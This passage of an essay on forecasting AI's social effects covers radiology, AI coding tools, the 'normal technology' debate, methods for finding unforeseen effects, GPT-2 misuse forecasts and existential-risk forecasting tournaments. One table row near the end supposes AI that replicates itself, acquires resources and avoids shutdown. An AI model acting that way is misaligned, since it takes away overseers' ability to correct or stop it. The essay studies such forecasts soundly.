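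But most of these models look for one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover even part of a normal day's work. About 60 per cent of models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of American scans. A model's performance can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from an unfamiliar hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

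Radiologists had already seen a tool do well in tests but bring little benefit in practice. In trials in the 1990s, doctors read mammograms more accurately with an early kind of computer-aided diagnosis than without it. The FDA approved it in 1998, and by 2010 it was used for about 74 per cent of American mammograms. But researchers found that community clinics that adopted the software performed 20 per cent more biopsies and detected no more cancer. In a 2004 trial, specialists who saw the computer's prompts identified barely half of the malignancies, while others who read the same films without prompts identified 68 per cent. Many of those who saw the prompts seem to have taken the absence of one as a sign that the film showed no cancer.

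#### What happened to radiologists

Hospitals use the newer systems mainly as assistants. Mousa cites an estimate from 2024 that 48 per cent of radiologists used AI at all. Software that reads scans without a doctor has to meet a much higher regulatory standard, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Even as assistants, detection tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to work out which detections are false, according to Curtis Langlotz of Stanford in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026).

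Meanwhile, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, the number of active American radiologists rose by about 10 per cent in ten years, and caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay in 2025 was $571,000, up 9 per cent in a year. Mousa gives a lower figure of $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015, but most of that increase was inflation, because consumer prices rose by more than a third over the decade. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025.

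Some evidence people cite against Hinton is less relevant. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) presents the forecast alongside a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technologists operate the scanners, but Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the images.

#### Which step failed

The forecast failed first at the capability step. By 2021 no system could replace a radiologist across the full range of scans, and narrow models' test results were a poor guide to how well they would work in hospitals. The forecast also failed at the deployment step, because hospitals did not let software read scans alone on any large scale.

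The step from automated reading to fewer radiologists was also weak, though one popular explanation for this is incomplete. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if AI takes over reading, doctors spend more time on their other tasks. In a 2012 study that Mousa cites, radiologists at three hospitals spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. If software took over all of that and nothing else changed, the hospitals would need 36 per cent fewer hours of radiologists' work. To keep all the radiologists busy, their other work would have to grow by 56 per cent (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56). As a reader of Mousa's article objected, reading scans may take up a much larger share of the time of radiologists who work from home and do little else.

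Growing demand explains more of the rise in radiologists' numbers. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists in Vancouver became 27 per cent more productive with plain X-rays and 98 per cent more productive with CT scans within a year. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. Doctors ordered more scans because results came back sooner, and imaging per insured American patient rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008. Cheaper reading may increase demand again, but radiologists' numbers have so far grown while AI assists them, and nobody has yet observed what happens when AI reads most scans alone.

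Gans and his co-authors came closer in *Prediction Machines* because they examined what radiologists do. They listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing the image, interpreting the machine's output and overruling it. They did not predict a boom, and they left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill these roles.

#### What Hinton and others said later

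In 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He was more critical of himself in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (June 2026), saying he had failed to see that cheaper readings would lead to more scans and had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked people and spent his days reading scans. He called himself "way early", still expected AI to read nearly all scans eventually, and did not know whether there would be more or fewer radiologists.

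These reasons are convincing, and they concern the steps he left out in 2016. But he gave no new date, so the claim that he was "early" can't be scored. In the same interview he predicted that AI would replace everyone in call centres, where he thinks demand will not grow much as calls get cheaper. Including demand improves his reasoning, but he again gave no date. His interviewer replied that in some firms AI handles the simple calls and staff spend longer on the rest.

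Whether AI can replace radiologists is still disputed. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospital system, said in 2026 that it could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if the rules allowed it. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reported that the system, the largest of its kind in the country, might soon replace some. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* disputes that AI is ready. So does a Texas radiologist who, in objecting to Dario Amodei's account of the specialty, wrote that the most technical part of the job "hasn't meaningfully changed", according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists criticize Anthropic CEO's recent comments about the specialty* (2026). Katz's hospitals would save money and radiologists would lose work, so a trial would be more useful than either side's opinion.

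Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine, and because a job so exposed to AI is thriving, he is more confident that AI will not displace people elsewhere. But insurers and payment rules require a licensed person to do radiologists' work. Few other workers have similar protection, so his confidence should extend mainly to the jobs that do.

### From more code to more software that people use

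Programmers have much less legal protection. A phone app doesn't need a licensed engineer's signature, and the work is already digital. If law were the main obstacle, faster coding should lead fairly directly to more software in use.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who was active in the same week a year earlier, partly to avoid comparing adopters with people who were already using AI privately. They studied three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types; agents that write code alongside a developer; and agents that complete a task alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

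| Stage of the work | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180 per cent, but releases by only 30 per cent. This chain measures how much of the gain remains at each stage, so unlike the accountancy chain, it involves no probabilities.

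Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain by weak links. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing and testing, and extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. In the simplest form of their model, with the values they fitted to the autocomplete data, a gain that multiplies output at one stage by *x* multiplies it at the next stage by:

(0.75*x*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

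Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by about 3.3. The formula converts this to a factor of 1.5 for files and, after four more stages, about 1.09 for releases, close to the measured 1.10. Even if autocomplete produced unlimited code, releases would rise by only about 9 per cent, because people would do all the later work at the same speed. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and chose its values to fit these figures, so the close match does not independently confirm it.

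More of the effect is lost when the software reaches the public. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome extensions also increased, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months stayed flat or fell. According to MIT Sloan's summary, the study found no matching rise in downloads or reviews.

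The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps mostly don't reach users, and that there can't be a hidden benefit from better matches between people and apps. They are probably right about most of the new apps, but the second conclusion seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubled while the share that reached ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 per cent, the number of new apps that reached ten ratings still rose by a third.

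The flat usage might mean that the new apps are poor or unfinished, or that users have no more time and attention to give them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which from their data. Better AI might improve the apps, but it would not give users more time.

The study has other limits. Developers chose when to adopt AI, and may have done so when they were about to become busier. To check this, the economists looked at people who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found that their commits rose by 23 per cent. Even if that whole rise came from timing, most of the increase with AI would remain. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where much of the benefit may lie, and it does not measure programmers' employment.

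### Whether capable systems remove the obstacles themselves

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect gaps like these to persist across the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society through ordinary adoption. In slides of the same title for the World Bank, Narayanan divides the process into methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Language models are a method, and a code editor built on them is a product. Early adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and adaptation is the slower change in organisations, law and habits.

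Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that different obstacles limit the speed of each stage. People learn new tools slowly but fairly predictably, while reforming an institution can take decades or fail. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious. Safety also slows adoption, because organisations must find out whether a system is reliable before they trust it with serious decisions. They think a more capable model would not remove these obstacles, because the obstacles lie outside the model, and they say the same about AI that improves its own design.

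Their opponents think this underestimates what very capable systems could do to overcome the obstacles. An AI that can do a scientist's work could design the clinical trials a regulator requires, write the application and adapt itself to each hospital's scanners. If it can also use the same screens, email and documents as an employee, a firm can give it work without reorganising first. Firms that hesitate may lose customers to new ones built around AI, and governments may relax their rules when they see other countries gaining. On this view, past technologies spread slowly because people had to do all the work of fitting them into society.

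Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely quickly, has replied to Narayanan and Kapoor. They say self-improving AI is central to his disagreement with them, and they think he mostly talks past them. (The two groups later set out what they agree on in a joint statement.) Another critic, oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but argues that a gradual start would not show that AI is like earlier technologies. That is fair, since slow adoption of today's systems is weak evidence about far more capable ones.

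Each position is convincing about a different kind of obstacle. A capable system could take over much of the paperwork, testing and software integration that now delays hospitals, but it could not produce five years of patient follow-up in a month or settle who should pay when it misses a tumour. People would have to decide who pays, although they might do so quickly if the savings were large enough. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that many limits on AI *should* stay outside the systems, and describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction". If a country kept doctors in charge because its voters wanted them there, that would not show that AI could not replace them.

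The coding data partly support both sides. With autocomplete, pull requests rose by about 31 per cent as much as commits did. With agents that work alongside a developer, the figure was 60 per cent, so more of the gain reached the next stage. But the corresponding figure for releases fell from 28 to 19 per cent. The agents seem to have moved the bottleneck closer to the user without removing it. Demirer and colleagues think the gap may narrow as AI takes on more of the later work.

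A useful test of the two positions is how long it takes for deeper changes to follow early use once a system can do the whole job, and whether that delay shrinks as systems improve while laws and staffing stay the same. A more capable model or a popular new app would not settle the question, because Narayanan and Kapoor already allow for rapid technical progress and distinguish early use from those deeper changes. In software, their opponents' case would be much stronger if a later generation of agents raised releases and use nearly as much as commits without firms hiring more reviewers or changing how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor would have the better case if releases stayed far behind commits through several generations, even though AI could review and test code as well as people.

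In radiology, the delay would begin when independent trials, at hospitals that supplied no training data, showed that software read common scans at least as well as radiologists. It would end when, say, a fifth of those scans no longer went to a radiologist. A fifteen-year delay would support Narayanan and Kapoor. A two-year delay would support their opponents if AI had done most of the work of satisfying regulators and insurers. New York could provide earlier evidence, because Katz blames the rules. If the state relaxed them and his hospitals still sent every scan to a radiologist, the rules would not have been the main obstacle.

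## Searching for effects that no question names

A forecaster can word a question about trainee accountants perfectly, answer it with good calibration, and still learn nothing about an effect that nobody asked about. Suppose someone had asked in February 2019 whether a government would use a language model to write propaganda by 2023. They would have learned nothing about pupils handing in essays written by a model, whether the answer was 20 or 70 per cent. Adding forecasters doesn't help, because a thousand people answering the same twenty questions only improve the probabilities for those twenty effects.

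Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, borrow the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's distinction between a failure of nerve, which is an inability to believe in a new capability, and a failure of imagination, which is an inability to foresee what the capability will bring. They think enthusiasm for AI has made the failure of nerve less of a worry. Open-ended forecasting tries to prevent the failure of imagination by collecting possible effects first and considering their probabilities later.

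### Ways of collecting possible effects

#### Free listing

The simplest method is to ask people in different positions to list every effect they can think of. To study secondary schools where every pupil has an AI tutor, the organisers might ask pupils, parents, teachers, examiners and the tutor's engineers. They should also look for people affected by a system they neither built nor use. Boyarskaya and colleagues give the examples of musicians on Spotify and academics graded by students on Rate My Professors. Everyone should write their list alone before any discussion, because the first idea spoken aloud tends to influence the rest.

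Someone then has to sort the answers into groups, preferably with a colleague checking. The size of a group shows how many people thought of an effect, but it is easily mistaken for how likely the effect is. People mention what they have recently read about, and group sizes also depend on how the sorter classifies the answers, as they did for the written worries of AI researchers.

Comparing two separate lists also gives a rough estimate of how many effects both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. Say teachers list 20 effects and parents list 15, with 10 on both lists. The parents found half of the teachers' effects. If they also found half of all the effects, the total is 15 ÷ 0.5 = 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing. The estimate will be too low if teachers and parents tend to miss the same effects, which is a good reason to choose groups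 with little in common.

#### Tracing second-order effects

In the early 1970s the futurist Jerome Glenn devised the "futures wheel" for tracing the consequences of a change. A small, mixed group writes the change in the middle of a sheet, puts its direct effects in a ring around it, and then adds the effects of those effects. For example, if pupils have AI tutors, homework may stop showing what a pupil can do. Schools may then rely more on supervised exams, and pupils with long illnesses may lose marks they used to earn at home. An effect that appears on several branches deserves more attention because it could come about in more than one way.

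Each further link makes an effect less likely to come about through that branch, as in the chain about trainee accountants. The diagram does not show this, because the outer ring is drawn the same way as the inner one.

#### Scenario writing

A scenario is a short story set in a particular future. Its writer has to decide who is involved, what they want and what goes wrong, which brings up details that a list leaves out. Researchers then extract the effects from the stories and group them.

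The same details make a story convincing. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1982 with 115 participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for both events, but both events can't be more likely than the suspension, since every future that contains both also contains the suspension. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to picture.

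Lay people can do this work in large numbers. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) asked 119 news consumers, technology developers and professional content producers to write scenarios about harm from generative AI in the news. They sorted the effects by theme and found that the three groups expected different ones. The same team then asked 106 Americans to write stories about personal chatbots, which could include good effects as well as bad. The effects they foresaw varied with their background and their attitude to AI.

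These differences are the best evidence that it helps to ask several kinds of people, since a team that consulted only developers would have collected a narrower set of effects. But neither study shows that lay writers predict effects more accurately, because nobody has yet checked their stories against what happened.

#### Role-play

In a role-played exercise, players act as ministers, company heads or other decision-makers, and a facilitator tells them what follows from each move. The exercise produces a record of decisions, including some that no player had planned. *Intelligence Rising*, a game about competition to build advanced AI, is a well-documented example whose facilitators drew on 43 sessions over four years. A move that recurs with different players is stronger evidence than a memorable move from a single session, although it may recur because the designers' rules reward it.

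Role-play has predicted the outcomes of real conflicts fairly well. In studies by Kesten Green, role-players' decisions matched what happened roughly six times in ten, while people who only gave their opinion were right about three times in ten. But Green supplied a list of possible outcomes, so his results don't show how well role-play finds effects that nobody has listed.

### What AI researchers wrote when a conference made them

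In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every author to discuss the possible social effects of their work, good and bad. This was close to a free-listing exercise for a whole field. But the incentives were weak, because authors could write that the requirement did not apply to them, and the organisers had said they would not reject any paper solely because of its statement.

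For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10 per cent of papers, and 25 per cent of those on theory, effectively opted out. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, and "negative" is also a technical term in machine learning. They also cite a survey in which the vast majority of researchers had spent less than two hours on their statement.

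To study the content of broader impact statements, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of them in random order for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. They identified themes as they read and stopped when new statements added little. The table lists some of the themes.

| Theme | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
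| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Employment and work | 6% |
| Media, mainly misinformation | 6% |

The most common theme was a technical virtue, which authors did not always connect to any effect on people. Some authors listed only benefits, and one wrote that the work "does not have any negative societal impacts". Nearly two-thirds of the 300 statements mentioned who might be affected. Only 31 mentioned when, and these were rarely more specific than "immediate" or "in the long run", so almost none of the statements can be scored.

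Boyarskaya and colleagues found a similar pattern in 35 early statements. Some authors counted the adoption of their method as a benefit in itself, treated harm as something that happens in wars or disasters, or left responsibility to the engineers who would later use the work. This last habit is a problem with general-purpose tools. For example, developers built some sentiment-detection software to assess product reviews, and others later used it to predict suicidal intent.

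I don't think the 6 per cent figure for employment shows that researchers in 2020 were unaware of the effect on jobs. The instructions required authors to discuss one paper, and a proof about optimisation doesn't put anyone out of work by itself.

Thousands of papers together might well have social effects that no single paper causes, and a rule applied to one paper at a time will tend to miss them.

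The authors also had similar vantage points. Two-thirds of the papers had an author at a North American institution, and three had an author at an African institution.

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on the social effects of AI. The statement covered misuse, fairness and energy use, and it listed fraudulent academic essays as a possible misuse two years before ChatGPT was released. One paper is weak evidence, but it suggests that having time and staff for the search helps to find more effects.

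In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist that included the question, "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" The discussion could go anywhere in the paper and counted towards the page limit, though authors got an extra page. Ashurst and colleagues point out that this makes the answers harder to study. They also think one year with little guidance was too short a trial of the original rule to judge it. Nanayakkara and colleagues say that authors probably wrote their statements at the end of their projects, when they could no longer change much.

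### What OpenAI feared from GPT-2

OpenAI made a more specific forecast in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, and released only a small version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) named four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing. It also allowed for applications "we can't yet anticipate".

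The company released larger versions in stages and looked for misuse in between. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff monitored forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. The people they found discussing misuse showed little technical skill. States and other well-resourced groups were much harder to observe. When the full model came out in November, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

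The fears look better when judged by what people did with later models:

- **Spam and phishing.** A program called AkiraBot used an OpenAI model to write unique messages, and spammers sent them to 80,000 websites. The activity went unnoticed for four months, according to OODAloop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters*. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing.
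- **Impersonation.** Scammers used ChatGPT while posing as law firms and American officials, as Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reported.
- **Faked posts.** An operation from China produced posts for both sides of divisive American debates, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025).

It is easier to foresee a kind of misuse than to foresee its scale. The Decoder reported that OpenAI judged one campaign promoting a German party to have had limited reach, though the company has an interest in saying so.

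OpenAI was also wrong about which misuses would be common. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says that the company had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, often for purposes it had not anticipated or had not expected to be so common, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI had known about medical spam but given it too little weight, while the role-play seems to have been missing from the 2019 list. The company had also limited the length of the model's output because it feared long misleading articles. The limits had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk.

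Other harms are missing because the list's heading limited it to *malicious* uses, which excluded harms that nobody intended. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* later included one such harm, convincing but subtly false text that can mislead users. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes how the company handles users who say they want to hurt themselves, and its admission that the model's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. A list of malicious uses is not a fair test of whether OpenAI could have foreseen these harms, but it does show that a heading can exclude effects as firmly as a fixed set of answers.

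The company also failed to foresee a benefit. In February it expected writing assistants, better dialogue systems, translation and speech recognition. By November, software that completes programmers' code was first in its table of uses people had found for GPT-2.

OpenAI's observations also depended on where it looked. It had first built its detection systems around the risks it anticipated, and an outside security firm, SentinelOne, found the AkiraBot spam. An outside reply to the GPT-2 announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), agreed that judging malicious use takes a team from several fields with a deep knowledge of their history. OpenAI did consult outsiders, including specialists in extremism, but a teacher or a psychiatrist might have added different items to the list.

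### Asking language models for possible harms

Language models can now produce such lists in seconds. In *AHA!* (2023), Buçinca and colleagues combined types of AI failure with the people each might affect, and asked both crowd workers and a language model to describe the resulting harm. They collected 4,113 descriptions of harm for five uses of AI. People and the model together gave more varied examples than either did alone, which is a reason to use a model alongside the group rather than in place of it.

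Rao and colleagues (2025) built RiskRAG, a tool that drafts a risk report for an AI model from 450,000 existing model descriptions and 600 real incidents. Developers preferred its reports to the standard ones. The standard reports were easy to improve on, because only 14 per cent of the existing descriptions mentioned risks at all, and most of those used text copied from elsewhere. Because RiskRAG draws on past incidents, it should be good at reminding developers of harms that have already happened. It is less likely to find a new kind of harm, and the developers' preference doesn't show whether the listed harms will occur.

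Models also write persuasive stories. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had GPT-4 write pairs of scenarios about AI in the media, with and without a European transparency rule, and asked 234 people to rate them for severity, plausibility and other qualities. Readers thought the rule would reduce harm to work and well-being but do little for social cohesion or security. These ratings measure what readers find believable, and fluent writing can raise them even if the scenario is no more likely to happen.

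### Nordmann's objection

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought this kind of work could do damage. In "If and Then" (2007), he criticised ethicists who wrote about the remote possibilities of nanotechnology. Their arguments began with an "if", a development that might conceivably happen, and moved to a "then", a consequence that seemed to demand attention now. Nordmann argued that readers forgot the "if" and attended to an imagined future instead of the present.

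One example is the claim that if AI tutors can read pupils' emotions, then we must decide who may see the results. A committee could spend a year on access rules without asking whether the software can read emotions. Nordmann regarded ethical concern as a scarce resource, so that year would take attention from other problems, perhaps one with the tutors that schools already use.

Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that speculation was the wrong thing to criticize. She argued that ethicists should concentrate on what is most valuable, which need not be what is current or most likely. In her view, ruling out speculative cases would leave science without ethical guidance and exclude some of the most important questions. In 2010, Armin Grunwald defended a more modest role for speculative work, which was to explore what a technology might mean before anyone knows enough to make a firm ethical judgment.

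The GPT-2 case partly supports both sides. OpenAI's warnings were speculative in 2019, and several of them came true, so a ban on speculation would have suppressed useful warnings. But the length limits illustrate Nordmann's worry, because the company spent effort on a vivid scenario while people misused the model in duller ways. Roache is right that a small chance of a very serious harm can deserve attention, but making that case requires saying roughly how small the chance is, and that number belongs in the "if". Writing "there is a 5 per cent chance that tutors will read emotions reliably by 2030" makes the objection much easier to answer.

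### From a long list to a few questions

A list of 25 effects on schools is too long to forecast well. The organisers can first merge effects that the same evidence would settle, and note the condition each one depends on. They can then ask whether anyone would act differently if an effect's probability were 60 per cent instead of 10, and set the effect aside for now if nobody would. Of the rest, the best to forecast are those on which informed people disagree, plus one or two that are unlikely but would be very serious. The number of people who mentioned an effect should count for little, since a school nurse, for example, may have been consulted to find effects that others would miss.

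Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions that show how an outcome depends on a decision. If one parent wrote that children would see less point in going to school, absence would be an observable sign, and forecasters could be asked: "In the school year 2029–30, will pupils at state secondary schools in England miss at least 10 per cent of sessions, according to the first official release?" They would answer twice, first assuming that the government has paid for an AI tutor for every pupil by September 2028, then assuming that it has not. If the answers are 35 and 25 per cent, a minister would want to discuss the 10-point gap. The gap does not isolate the tutors' effect, because a government might be more likely to buy tutors if attendance is already falling.

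Some effects don't show up in any statistic. If the worry is that parents will change their minds about what school is for, researchers could ask a sample of parents now and again in 2030. They have to start before AI tutors arrive, or they will have nothing to compare the later answers with.

The organisers can also forecast how much their own list will miss. They could seal it, ask 100 teachers in 2030 to name the biggest change that AI has brought to their school, and count the answers that match nothing on it. A forecaster could predict 30 such answers, for example, without knowing what they will be.

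## Setting forecasters who disagree to work on the same questions

Once organisers have found a question on which informed people disagree, they can ask those people to work on it together, which is called adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes it as a way of resolving scientific conflicts, in which researchers with clashing models design studies together to test their competing predictions. Forecasters can rarely test their predictions by experiment, so they design questions together and wait for the outcomes.

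Suppose an AI executive gives a 70 per cent chance that large accountancy firms will halve their intake of trainees by 2030, and a labour economist gives it 5 per cent. The organisers first recruit several people from each camp, because two individuals may differ for reasons nobody else shares. Each side then summarises the other's case and revises the summary until the other side accepts it. The economist may learn that the executive assumed only that partners would stop training people they did not expect to need, not that software would do all of a trainee's work.

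Next, the two camps look for cruxes that events will settle soon, such as whether any of the four largest firms will cut its 2028 intake by a quarter. The executive thinks this is 60 per cent likely. He would raise his forecast from 70 per cent to 90 if it happened and lower it to 40 if it did not. The economist thinks it is 10 per cent likely, and would move from 5 per cent to 32 if it happened and to 2 if it did not. Each person's revised forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is, must average to their current forecast (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70, and 0.1 × 32 + 0.9 × 2 = 5), which helps to catch careless answers. This would be an unusually good crux, because the gap between the two forecasts would shrink from 65 points to 58 if a firm made the cut and to 38 if none did.

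Finally, they agree which firms to count, whose figures to use, and who will rule on doubtful cases. As with the question about AI tutors, the conditional forecasts do not isolate a cause, since a firm might cut its intake because of a recession.

### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, describes four stages of deliberation. Participants first worked alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's forecasts and reasons and could revise its own. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

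The groups still ended far apart on AI. The median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3 per cent chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 and 0.38 per cent.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes people who thought the tournament had been a poor test of persuasion. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI and extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion was too little time to absorb them when there were a dozen other questions to answer. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted he had almost forgotten that intelligent people could think AI was mostly hype, and that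 he was unprepared to argue with them.

#### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened in AI.

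| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. A reader who used to trust the groups equally should now trust the experts more on AI capability. How much more depends on whether the four results are independent. The experts' probabilities were about two to four times the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same improvement in language models probably explains all four. If they count as a single result, the ratio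 is nearer 3 to 1.

The experts were further off on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The two groups were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow trends. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat extending the trend.

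The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The AI results are therefore a good reason to prefer the experts' forecasts of AI capabilities over the next few years, but a much weaker reason to accept their estimate of extinction risk. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including one on labour force participation in rich countries, which will test forecasts about society as well as AI capabilities.

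### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned researchers

The institute designed its next study partly to answer the tournament's critics. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 sceptics, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent, and 11 concerned participants, whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Many of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

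Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They argued on a private forum and in hour-long one-to-one calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's view. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls. Most of the sceptics also questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Participants and staff thought of about 250 possible cruxes. The staff turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, then wrote four more careful questions on which people spent about an hour each.

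At the start, the median sceptic gave an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 a 0.10 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25 per cent. Eight weeks later, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. The discussion explained only a little of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing error. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 per cent, so it is hard to say that they moved towards the concerned participants.

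The institute published its report in March 2024 with a subtitle about the method's "potential and pitfalls". A version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 with a less hopeful title, which Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists as "Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration".

#### Events that would change their minds

The two camps wanted to know different things. The table gives median answers to five of the questions. Before considering any of these events, the median concerned participant put the risk at 25 per cent and the median sceptic put it at 0.1 per cent.

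| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other, for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
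| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

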